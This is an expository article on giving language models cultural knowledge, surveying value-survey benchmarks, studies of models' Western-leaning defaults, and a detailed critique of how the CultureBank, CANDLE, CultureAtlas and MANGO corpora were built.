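# Adding cultural knowledge to language models through curated corpora and value-aligned fine-tuning

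## What cultural grounding is and why language models need it

Cultural grounding means making a language model's answers depend on accurate information about the practices, norms or values of a particular group of people. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to follow others. Many of the questions people ask them have different right answers in different places, such as how to behave as a dinner guest. Some hosts expect guests to take off their shoes at the door, while others would find it odd. Some take an empty plate as a compliment to the cooking, while others think the guest is still hungry and serve more. Useful advice depends on who the hosts are, so a model that gives everyone the same advice applies one group's manners to all the others.

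### Knowledge, norms and values

Cultural knowledge consists of facts about what members of a group do, know or expect, such as which gifts a guest brings or which dishes belong to a holiday. A norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a given setting, and people who ignore it usually face some disapproval. Cultural values are what members of a group consider good or important, such as obedience or independence in children. Researchers usually measure values with surveys. The three overlap, because facts about a group's norms and values are also cultural knowledge. A model may have learned that most people in a country disapprove of divorce and still write as though divorce were unobjectionable when the user doesn't mention the country.

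A model can also know a custom and fail to apply it. For example, it could list a country's table manners correctly and then approve of a guest in a story who breaks them. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) distinguishes tests of factual recall from NormAd, a set of questions that test whether a model can apply cultural knowledge in situations such as greeting someone or dining with them.

Language models can contain information about a country's values that their default answers don't reflect. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, put ten survey questions to four models of that year (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus) and compared the answers with national survey results from 40 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions, on a scale where the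 average country is 0.40 units from the midpoint of all countries. A model that always gave the midpoint would have done better. When the prompt named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24, which shows that the models already had the information.

Two other papers support this reading. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined the numerical states inside models as they processed material about different countries. Countries that produced similar states also tended to have similar survey answers. The match held across 903 pairs of countries and was stronger than geography alone would predict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared what models predict people will do in a moral dilemma with what the models would choose themselves. The two differed consistently, with the models choosing what one ought to do even where they predicted that most people would act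 otherwise.

### What shapes a model's answer

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can change what the model says about the dinner. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and other sources. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, describe the result as a statistical prior over human opinions, meaning that the model is likely to say what many writers say. Those writers are an uneven sample of humanity. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data come from. Most came from Europe and North America, with East Asia next, and creators in Africa and South America accounted for under 0.2 percent of the total.

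After pretraining, developers use supervised fine-tuning to train the model further on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. This teaches it to answer a question where it might otherwise just continue the text. In preference tuning, people mark the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people comparing answers like guests to be punctual and frank, the model's advice will shift toward those preferences.

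The evidence is mixed on how much of a model's outlook comes from these later stages. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites David Rozado's finding that most conversational models give left-leaning political answers, while the same models give comparatively neutral ones before fine-tuning. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, reports that such training also narrows the range of values a model expresses. In 2023, however, researchers at Anthropic varied the amount of RLHF in their own model and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled.

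Retrieval and prompting change only the model's input. In retrieval-based grounding, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, such as a page on Korean table manners, and adds them to the input. Cultural prompting only tells the model which culture to answer for.

A cultural corpus is a collection of texts or structured records chosen because they describe cultures. It can serve as training data or as the collection to search. Value-aligned fine-tuning is further training meant to bring a model's answers to value questions closer to those of a chosen population. It needs data on what that population values, which researchers have mostly taken from surveys that social scientists designed for other purposes.

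### The surveys behind the research

The World Values Survey (WVS) is the most widely used survey of cultural values. It began in 1981 and has run in seven waves. In the most recent, from 2017 to 2022, interviewers questioned more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and territories. Its topics include religion, trust, migration, corruption, economic values, science, security and political participation. Many of the questions are direct. For example, respondents rate acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They also pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home from a list that includes obedience, independence and religious faith.

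The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed such answers into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority and conventional family norms, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, centred on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how countries are placed on the map using ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and two composite indices, one for post-materialist goals and one for autonomy. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds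 a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers, reduces these indicators to the two axes. Each respondent gets a score on both axes, and a country's coordinates are the weighted national averages of those scores.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, developed a different scheme from surveys of IBM employees. Its current questionnaire uses 24 questions to measure six dimensions. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) lists them as power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity (competition and achievement over care and modesty), long-term orientation and indulgence. Hofstede's scheme covers workplaces and relations with superiors more than the Inglehart-Welzel map does, and covers religion and sexual morality much less.

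Both schemes describe a nation by an average, and *Fluent but Foreign* repeats the common criticism that this treats nations as culturally uniform. Scholars of values disagree about how serious this problem is, as Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) describe in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as strong cultural units that influence values more than the demographic groups inside them do. The paper also cites Alemán and Woods, who argue that outside advanced post-industrial democracies the WVS items may not mean the same thing from one country to the next, which casts doubt on any comparison of a model with "Egyptian values".

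### Whose answers models give by default

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was the first of two studies that set the pattern for this research. The researchers built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. They put these to one Anthropic model whose pretraining text was mostly English and whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. The similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far two distributions differ, averaged over all questions.

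The model's default answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries, but they were far more lopsided than any population's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.7 percent of Turks and 83.1 percent of Russians chose it. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers were still not closest to those of Russians. Asking how a Russian would answer did shift them, but sometimes exaggerated Russian views. The probability of calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8 to 73.9 percent, though only about 31 percent of Russians say so.

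In the second study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They asked each model the map's ten questions, telling it to answer as an average human being, and varied the wording in ten ways for all but the oldest model. They measured each model's distance from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. (These units are much larger than those of Daryani and colleagues.) GPT-3.5-turbo was nearest to Sweden and farthest from Jordan, at 5.14 units. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed on the other axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were on the secular side and GPT-4-turbo was on the traditional side. Naming a country in the prompt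 moved the three GPT-4 models closer to that country for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

Both studies tested only models from American companies, and those models are now several generations old. Later measurements differ in the details but broadly agree with the earlier results. Liu and colleagues compared eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with all 66 countries and territories in the latest WVS wave. They used a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar, and it did not match China especially well.

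Where a company is based has little effect on whose values its models reflect. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral questionnaire and 19 WVS questions about which acts are justifiable, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American respondents than the American models did, but this difference was about a tenth the size of the lean. Czolgowski and Iyasele told three open models, from the United States, Poland and China, to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education. They also found no advantage for models answering as people from their own country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese people.

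The skew also appears within societies. Wightman and colleagues compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024. They scored each person's agreement with each model from 0 to 1, and the average ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, with a gap of 0.09. Richer, more educated and less religious people agreed more, and Muslims scored lowest of all the demographic groups. The national gaps hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits, so demographic differences do not explain them.

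However, describing models' values as Western oversimplifies them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) queried 106 models 150,000 times each and compared them with about 95,000 WVS respondents on ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as power, tradition and self-direction. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were farther from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. This need not contradict the earlier results, because a model can be closest to Finland on a two-dimensional map and still have a profile that no population has when researchers measure more dimensions.

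The lean towards self-expression has held up best. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with twelve models, most of them small or older. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, all landed in the self-expression half, although changing the prompt's tone could move a model by up to 2.4 map units. Daryani and colleagues found a trace of the lean even when prompts named the country. Claude, GPT and Qwen all placed countries higher on that axis than the surveys do, and only Gemini did not. The direction of the skew is much better established than the exact position of any one model.

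### Whether models should adapt

Few would object to correcting a model's skewed cultural defaults on plain facts. Its advice to a dinner guest in Amman should be right about Amman. The case for adapting values is harder to make, but there are serious arguments for it. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) starts from the legal rights that let minority cultures run schools and other institutions on their own terms. A religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum brings secular Western reasoning, as the default, into an institution those rights protect. Tao and colleagues worry about everyday uses such as email, where people who draft with a model's help may convey attitudes they do not hold, and coworkers may then misjudge them.

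The main objection concerns what some majorities believe. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, collects cases that are more than harmless differences in custom. UNICEF estimates that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries most adults do. Well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people oppose accepting gay and lesbian people. A model faithful to those majorities would have to present same-sex attraction as an illness or leave same-sex couples out of its answers, which would go against the large AI companies' public commitments. A model that declines to do so overrules the local majority, so its developers can hardly describe it as neutral between cultures.

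*Justice After Identity* (2026) observes that a system can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities, and that "human values" might mean average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. No survey can settle which of these a model should follow. Averages can also mislead, since a moderate answer may match nobody's view in a population split into opposed camps.

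Nationality is a weak guide to an individual's views. On the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used, the average Chinese profile resembled individual Americans slightly more than it resembled individual Chinese respondents. A woman in Cairo who asks a model for advice about her marriage may want to know what her neighbours think, or she may want a way around their expectations. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) used 101 WVS questions to test how four models respond to being told a user's country. Telling GPT-5.4 the country changed its answers but brought them only 0.007 closer, on a scale from 0 to 1, to those of people there. Asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer brought them 0.073 closer. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a user's nationality should change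 a model's answer.

A group's values also change over time. Daryani and colleagues found that when the prompt gave no year, the values models attributed to a country best matched surveys taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. A model that adapts to a population may therefore be adapting to the values of its recent past. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025) adds that using AI may itself change people's values, and a fixed description of those values would miss the change.

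Most proposals fall between applying one standard to everybody and deferring fully to the majority in each culture. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life and reason about the trade-offs, within limits that protect liberty and pluralism, and it concedes that not everyone accepts those limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes good values as care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed list of correct values, which leaves a great deal to the model's judgment in each case. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) raises the practical question of how far any method should be allowed to move a model towards a country's preferences. Developers can let a model fully adopt a country's preferences on table manners,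 but on the punishment of children, many of them would only have it describe accurately what people there believe.

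## How CultureBank turns online posts into cultural records

CultureBank is a collection of about 23,000 short records of what groups of people do, which researchers at Stanford University and IBM extracted from TikTok and Reddit comments. Earlier collections relied mostly on Wikipedia and online articles, which are cleaner than social media but miss much of everyday life (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024). These collections also tend to state customs flatly, as in "Japanese people don't tip", although members of a group differ. Comments offered both everyday detail and disagreement. The researchers present CultureBank as a complement to collections from formal sources and don't claim that it describes any culture completely.

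CultureBank calls each record a cultural descriptor. Each descriptor states who does what, in which setting, and how far the commenters agreed. CultureBank produces these records with a pipeline, a series of programs that each work on the previous program's output, so an early mistake can carry through to the finished record.

### The comments

The researchers used TikTok's research interface to collect 34,000 posts tagged #culturaldifference or #cultureshock and 720,000 English comments, from May 2019 to August 2023. People tend to post about cultures when something has surprised them, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data therefore overstate striking differences and underrepresent mundane or widely shared habits. They kept to English because the open models they used handled other languages poorly, so a person in Osaka can contribute to the Japanese records only by writing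 in English.

Reddit users rarely use such tags, so the researchers also searched posts and comments for keywords related to culture. This gave them 7 million comments, dating back to 2005. The five forums with the largest number of relevant comments were AskAnAmerican, france, explainlikeimfive, AskEurope and thenetherlands. Four are about the United States or Europe, and explainlikeimfive is for general explanations.

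### From six comments to one record

The six comments below, about tipping in Japan, illustrate what each step does. The first is adapted from an illustration by Shi and colleagues. The other five and the resulting record are invented. The last column gives the mark the pipeline would plausibly assign each comment for the claim that customers tip.

| Comment | Who wrote it (unknown to the pipeline) | Mark |
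|---|---|---|
| I left a tip in Japan and the owner gave it back. | American tourist | 0 |
| Nobody tips here in Osaka. | Resident | 0 |
| I always leave some coins in Tokyo restaurants and nobody minds. | Australian tourist | 1 |
| Tip a waiter in Japan and he'll chase you to the airport lol | Someone joking | 0 |
| My cousin says tipping is rude in Japan. | Someone who has never been there | 0 |
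| We tipped our guide in Kyoto and she was delighted. | Canadian tourist | 1 |

**Filtering for relevance.** A small language model, DistilBERT, first sorts comments into cultural and non-cultural. Three student researchers labelled 280 comments to train it. They were told to drop only plainly irrelevant comments, such as "cool post", and to keep borderline ones, such as "we also do the same". On 100 other comments, the model was right 79 percent of the time. It found 78 percent of the cultural comments, and 69 percent of the comments it labelled cultural were in fact cultural. If that rate held for the whole collection, more than 120,000 of the 400,000 TikTok comments that passed were not cultural. The next step can reject those, but it can't recover the cultural comments that the filter removed. The model did badly on Reddit's longer comments, so the researchers trained another on 1,000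 examples labelled by GPT-4.

**Extracting the fields.** Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, then reads each TikTok comment with its video's description and extracts the group, the setting, the people involved and what they do. The researchers told the model to leave out practices that aren't distinctive of one group, and to return nothing if it couldn't tell which group a comment was about. The first rule excludes trivia, but also customs that many cultures share, even ones a newcomer would need to know. For Reddit, the researchers instead used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, after training it on 1,000 extractions by GPT-4.

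Three researchers checked Llama's output on 240 examples and found 82 percent of the fields correct. On a separate set of 80 examples, their judgments agreed with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If errors are independent, a comment with four filled fields has less than a 50 percent chance of being entirely correct. Later steps can average out a random error in one of twenty comments, but they can't correct an error the model makes every time.

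Jokes can enter the records at this step because the instructions don't include a check for whether a comment is serious. The model could take the fourth comment literally and write that Japanese waiters chase customers who tip. Outsiders' behaviour can also be recorded under the wrong group. In the illustration by Shi and colleagues, a traveller leaves the tip, but the extracted group is Japan and the actor is "customers", so the claim then reads as though it were about how Japanese people behave.

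**Rewriting negative claims.** Clustering software can put "Japanese people tip" and "Japanese people do not tip" into different clusters, which would hide the disagreement between them. The researchers therefore added an optional step that uses simple rules to rewrite negative claims as positive ones and reverse their marks. For example, the Osaka resident's comment changes from "people do not tip", marked 1, to "people tip", marked 0.

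To cluster similar claims, the software first groups similar names for the same people. Within each group of people, it joins the fields of every claim into one text and converts the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then repeatedly merges the claims or clusters whose numbers are closest. The researchers discarded every cluster with fewer than five comments, because a practice that only one or two people mention may be a personal experience. This threshold also removes real customs of groups that few people write about in English.

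The evidence on the quality of the clusters is mixed. They matched one student researcher's grouping with 93 percent accuracy, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers had used the same data to choose the clustering settings. The average silhouette score, which compares how close items are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other one, was 0.14 on a scale from -1 to 1. A value so near zero means that many clusters overlap. In the example, the comment about the Kyoto guide joins the comments about restaurants because both concern tips in Japan, although what people expect of guides and waiters may differ. The opposite mistake, splitting one custom into two clusters, is harder to notice because if each cluster has only four comments, both disappear.

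**Summarising each cluster.** Another Mixtral model condenses each cluster into a single record. The researchers trained it on 1,000 summaries written by GPT-4, after the untrained model had often failed to handle mixed opinions within a cluster. Two student researchers rated its summaries at 89.7 percent for fidelity to the comments and 96.6 percent for coherence. The model's instructions are to keep only the dominant opinion when comments conflict. The record's wording therefore leaves out the minority view, although the collection is meant to preserve different views, and only a number indicates the disagreement.

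The researchers then merged synonymous labels, such as "Aboriginal Australians" and "Indigenous Australians", under the more frequent name. A language model found 100 recurring themes, which the researchers reduced by hand to 36 topics. A model then assigned each record to one of these topics.

Shi and colleagues used three tools to flag unsuitable records. They used Perspective API, a content-moderation service, to score text for toxicity, insults, threats and similar problems, and set a low threshold of 0.2. They also trained a classifier on 800 examples, which was 77 percent accurate on a small test, and made a list of keywords that includes "alcohol", "prison", "socialism" and "colorism". They then reviewed the flagged records by hand, under rules that called for removing very personal experiences, very subjective opinions, controversial material unrelated to culture, and anything involving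 discrimination, bullying or derogatory terms. Finally, they used software to detect and remove personal information. Human review makes it less likely that a useful record is removed because of a keyword alone, but the rules still favour pleasant or neutral customs over conflict within a society. The researchers warn that stereotypes and negative content may remain.

The invented comments would end up as a record like this one, which has all eleven fields of a cultural descriptor:

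| Field | What it holds | Invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural group | The people the claim is about | Japanese |
| Context | The setting | In Japan, in restaurants |
| Goal | The purpose of the behaviour | To show gratitude |
| Actor | Who acts | Customers |
| Recipient | Who is at the receiving end | Service staff |
| Relation | How the two are related | Customer to staff |
| Actor's behaviour | What the actor does | Try to leave a tip |
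| Recipient's behaviour | How the recipient responds | Return the tip |
| Other description | Anything that fits nowhere else | Tipping may seem rude |
| Topic | One of 36 topics | Social Norms and Etiquette |
| Agreement | The share of comments marked 1 | 0.3 |

Each record also lists the years its comments date from and the approximate size of its cluster. To test chatbots, the researchers added a scenario, a fictional user and a question to each record. For example, a record about tipping in Japan is paired with a generous American traveller who wants to thank the staff without offending anyone. The researchers checked 50 of these questions and found that 86 percent fitted the record they came from.

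### What the agreement score means

The agreement score is an average. If a cluster has *n* comments and comment *i* has the mark *aᵢ*, which is 0 or 1, then

agreement = (*a₁* + *a₂* + … + *aₙ*) / *n*,

rounded to one decimal place. Two of the six invented comments have the mark 1, so the score is 2/6, or 0.3.

This score doesn't mean that 30 percent of Japanese people tip. Both comments marked 1 came from tourists, and the only resident said that nobody tips. People choose whether to comment on a TikTok video, and many who do don't belong to the group under discussion. In the April 2024 preprint, Shi and colleagues defined the score as the percentage of people who agree. The version they published that November defines it more accurately as the percentage of commenters in the cluster who agree. In one of the paper's tests, however, they still treat any score above 0.5 as showing that most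 of the group agrees.

The mark is also ambiguous. In the paper's text, 1 means the comment agrees with the extracted claim, but the instructions to the model define 1 as a norm and 0 as a taboo. If an Icelander confirms that parents there let babies nap outdoors in the cold but adds that they shouldn't, the practice is a norm and gets a 1 under the instructions, even though the commenter disapproves. A habit that is merely uncommon is neither a norm nor a taboo, but the model still has to pick one.

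The score also depends on how the claim is worded. If the record stated that customers *don't* tip, the same six comments should give 0.7. But the pipeline assigns the marks before it writes the summary, so a summary that restores the negative can get the score for the opposite claim. One published record about Australians states that tipping "is not common or expected", with a score of 0.5. Half the commenters may have disputed this, or the score may mix marks for tipping with marks for not tipping. Another record describes South Africans as frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes, with a score of 0.1. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that some people are frustrated and others are not. The setting is given only as "when paying for items", so a reader can't tell whether the complaint is about shops in South Africa or abroad.

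The numbers are even less reliable when clusters are small. Of the 1,169 TikTok records set aside for testing, 924, or 79 percent, are based on 20 comments or fewer. Suppose a cluster has the minimum of five comments and four are marked 1. Even if the five writers were a random sample of the group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 28 to 99 percent. Five comments under one popular video may also echo each other, in which case they provide less evidence than five separate reports.

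Some of these problems combine when a model rewrites a record as prose. The researchers had GPT-3.5 turn records into short paragraphs, which they later used to train models. They asked it to express the score in words and suggested "highly controversial among the sampled population" for low scores. One published paragraph about Japan states that it is "customary for customers to attempt to tip", that Japanese culture considers this rude or unnecessary, and that the practice is highly controversial. But a low score for tipping can mean that nearly all the commenters agreed that people don't tip, in which case the paragraph presents a consensus as a controversy. It also makes attempting to tip sound like a Japanese custom.

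Such wording matters because later projects often use the prose and ignore the separate fields. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), for instance, adds a sentence summary of each of the 22,990 records to a collection that a model searches for relevant passages. If a summary is misleading, the model can't check it against the original comments.

The score is still useful as a warning. A middling value shows that the comments disagreed, so someone should check the record more closely before relying on it. A high value in a large cluster shows that many comments in English repeat the claim, but neither value can replace a survey of the group.

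### Size and spread

Reddit and TikTok contributed similar numbers of finished records, although the researchers started with far more Reddit material. Extraction required the most computation, taking four days on 32 GPUs for TikTok alone, so they ran it on only a random sample of the relevant Reddit comments.

| Stage | TikTok | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments collected | 720,000 | 7 million |
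| Kept as culturally relevant | 400,000 | 2.6 million |
| Sent for extraction | 400,000 | 528,000 |
| Left after extraction | 400,000 | 493,000 |
| Clusters of five or more comments | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Finished records | 11,754 | 11,236 |
| Named cultural groups | 730 | 1,850 |

The extraction model could record any group it found in a comment, so CultureBank's groups include nationalities, Californians, Italian Americans and even "people from cold weather". These groups overlap, since Californians are also Americans, so the group counts don't mean that CultureBank covers 1,850 cultures. Groups average 16 records each in the TikTok data and 6 in the Reddit data. Shi and colleagues don't report how many records each group has, but the groups people discuss most probably have far more than the rest.

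*Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) filtered CultureBank for entries about the Black and African diaspora to find questions for comparing ChatGPT with ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot for Black users. The filter found 130 questions from Reddit and 141 from TikTok. Since each record has one question, these make up about 1.2 percent of the collection, although the diaspora is spread over several continents.

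The topics differ sharply between platforms. Social norms and etiquette is the largest TikTok topic, at 12.9 percent, followed by food and dining at 7.8 percent. On Reddit, those two together make up less than 9 percent. Cultural exchange (19.8 percent) and community and identity (19.0 percent) dominate there instead. Someone who wants to know how to behave at a dinner in another country will therefore find more in the TikTok half. Religious practices account for under 1 percent of the records on each platform, although religion shapes what people eat, wear and celebrate in much of the world. Some of those customs probably appear under food, clothing or festivals, because each record has only one topic. A further 6.7 percent of TikTok records and 5.5 percent of Reddit records are filed as miscellaneous. (These percentages come from counts slightly larger than the final collection.)

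### How the researchers checked the records

Four researchers each assessed 50 finished records from a random sample of 200. They checked whether each record was well formatted, whether they could trace its claim to other information on the internet, and whether it was meaningful. "Americans experience culture shock when travelling" would fail the last test because it doesn't mention what shocks them, while a record about Americans noticing different units of measurement would pass. The researchers' judgments on a separate set of 50 records agreed with a kappa of 0.8.

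| Records from | Passed on format | Passed on traceability | Passed on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 98.5% | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| Reddit | 95.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% |

If the samples are typical, about 3,500 of the 22,990 records are too generic to be of much use. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to work out which norms apply in a situation, filtered CultureBank's scenarios for relevance and used the remaining 1,885 as a test.

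Shi and colleagues counted a claim as traceable if an internet search turned up enough related information. They chose this standard because the records come from people's own accounts and the researchers checking them might not belong to the groups described. Traceability is a much weaker standard than truth. A false belief that many people repeat online can easily pass, and a true custom that nobody has described elsewhere may fail.

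*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) used CultureBank to produce training examples about British culture, and it describes CultureBank's contents as "validated by members of the respective cultural groups". Shi and colleagues report no such validation. Student researchers with experience in research on culture and language technology did the checking, but none of the checks required them to belong to the cultural group described.

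### Descriptions and stereotypes

Better models could reduce many of the extraction and clustering mistakes. A more basic objection is that comments about a culture are poor evidence of how its people live. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) discuss CultureBank among several collections mined from what people say about cultures, and argue that these collections can only capture stereotypes.

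Zhou and colleagues base their argument on a distinction from linguistics. A woman from the American Midwest who calls a fizzy drink "pop" gives evidence of where she comes from, whereas somebody who remarks that Midwesterners say "pop" is expressing a belief about them, which may be true but is a different kind of evidence. Collections like CultureBank gather such remarks. According to Zhou and colleagues, these collections therefore mainly record how the writers see the world, perhaps in a post about culture shock, and leave out what people do without talking about it. Beliefs can also become outdated. People still describe Pittsburghers in terms that date from the city's industrial, working-class past, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

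Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that such data are useless, because beliefs about a group usually grow out of something the group did. Their objection matters more for some records than for others. In one CultureBank record, people in Chinese cities rely heavily on mobile payments, which visitors can see and residents can easily confirm. It takes more knowledge to judge whether a refused tip shows politeness, pride or shop policy, and tourists often have to guess. The traceability check can't establish whether their guesses are right, since stereotypes are easy to find online.

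A cultural descriptor has no field for whose perspective a claim reflects, so in the tipping example, the Osaka resident's comment counts as much as the joke about the airport. Shi and colleagues recommend that future collections record this information.

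## Corpora built from web text, encyclopedias, models and local contributors

CultureBank depends on what people choose to post on social media. Other cultural corpora draw on ordinary web pages, Wikipedia, language model output, or people writing about their own culture. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) examined 320 papers that introduce cultural datasets and found that few rely on a single method. Most combine existing material or a language model with human writers and checkers. CANDLE, CultureAtlas, MANGO and Palm each rely heavily on one source, which makes it easier to see what that source contributes.

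### Web pages

CANDLE is a program that searches web pages for general statements about cultures. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, ran it on C4, a cleaned web crawl of 365 million English pages. They looked for statements about 272 places, 14 religions and 100 occupations, on topics such as food, drinks, clothing and rituals.

The program starts with the 8 billion sentences in C4 and keeps the 300 million that mention a country or its people. Rules about grammar and wording then select the sentences that generalise, which leaves 13 million. For example, they keep a sentence stating that Germans like currywurst but reject one about a trip to Germany to eat currywurst. To find the sentences about food, a language model estimates how likely each one is to concern food and how likely it is to concern each unwanted topic, such as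 business or politics. The program keeps a sentence if the food estimate is at least 0.5 and no other estimate exceeds 0.3, which leaves 769,000.

Next, the program groups sentences with similar meanings into 42,000 clusters, and GPT-3 writes summary sentences for them. Filters remove clusters that draw on too few websites or match any of about 200 patterns written by hand. The patterns catch restaurant advertisements, which often contain "the menu", and animal breeds such as the German Shepherd. This leaves 8,800 clusters about national food. The whole collection has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters.

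CANDLE ranks the clusters by the average of four scores: how often the claim appears, how specific it is, how clearly it concerns the topic, and how distinctive it is. The distinctiveness score is based on the ratio

all sentences on the topic / sentences that make a similar claim about any group.

Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 sentences about national food call some country's food delicious. The ratio of all sentences to those making that claim is 5. If only 50 name tofu as a main ingredient, the ratio is 2,000. The program takes the logarithm of the ratio and rescales it to between 0 and 1. This lowers the ranking of empty praise, but also of customs that many countries share.

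Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated how plausible the statements were from 0 to 2. CANDLE's summaries averaged 1.50 for the United States, China, India, Germany and France, and 1.25 in another sample from 196 countries. The lower score may mean that CANDLE is less accurate on countries that English speakers write about less, or that the raters were less sure about those countries, since workers on the site are mostly American or Indian. The two samples also differed in their mix of topics, which may have affected the scores. One percent of the summaries were judged offensive by at least one rater, compared with 18 percent for StereoKG, an earlier collection mined from questions on Reddit and Twitter.

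### Wikipedia

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, used Wikipedia because its editors review each other's work and its pages contain less noise than the open web. To build CultureAtlas, they looked up pages on each country's holidays, dining etiquette, marriage customs, education and similar topics, then followed links up to two steps away. They also took the versions of these pages in the culture's main language and translated them into English, since different language versions often contain different details.

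The researchers collected 41,000 pages containing 907,000 sentences. Language models removed sentences about single events, such as one year's university rankings, and the researchers made the rest understandable without the surrounding text. About 127,000 sentences remained. The software also extracted any country, region, ethnic group, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation that a sentence mentioned or implied. These details help when only some people in a country follow a custom. In southern China, for instance, married people typically give red envelopes to unmarried people at New Year. If the record listed only the country, this custom would appear to apply to everyone in China.

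The accuracy check was small, with five judges reviewing ten random samples from each processing step. They accepted 49.5 percent of the original sentences and 93.2 percent of the rewritten ones, so rewriting clearly helped. But ten samples are too few to reliably detect an error that affects one record in fifty. The judges identified with regions and groups in the United States, China, Korea and India, but the collection covers 193 countries.

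### A language model

*Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) describes MANGO, which was built by three of the four researchers behind CANDLE. This time they prompted GPT-3.5 instead of searching the web. Some prompts named a concept, such as chopsticks, and asked how cultures differ on it. Others named a culture, such as Japan, and asked for contrasts with other cultures. Because the model supplied the other half of each concept-culture pair, the researchers avoided a very large number of prompts about pairs that make no sense.

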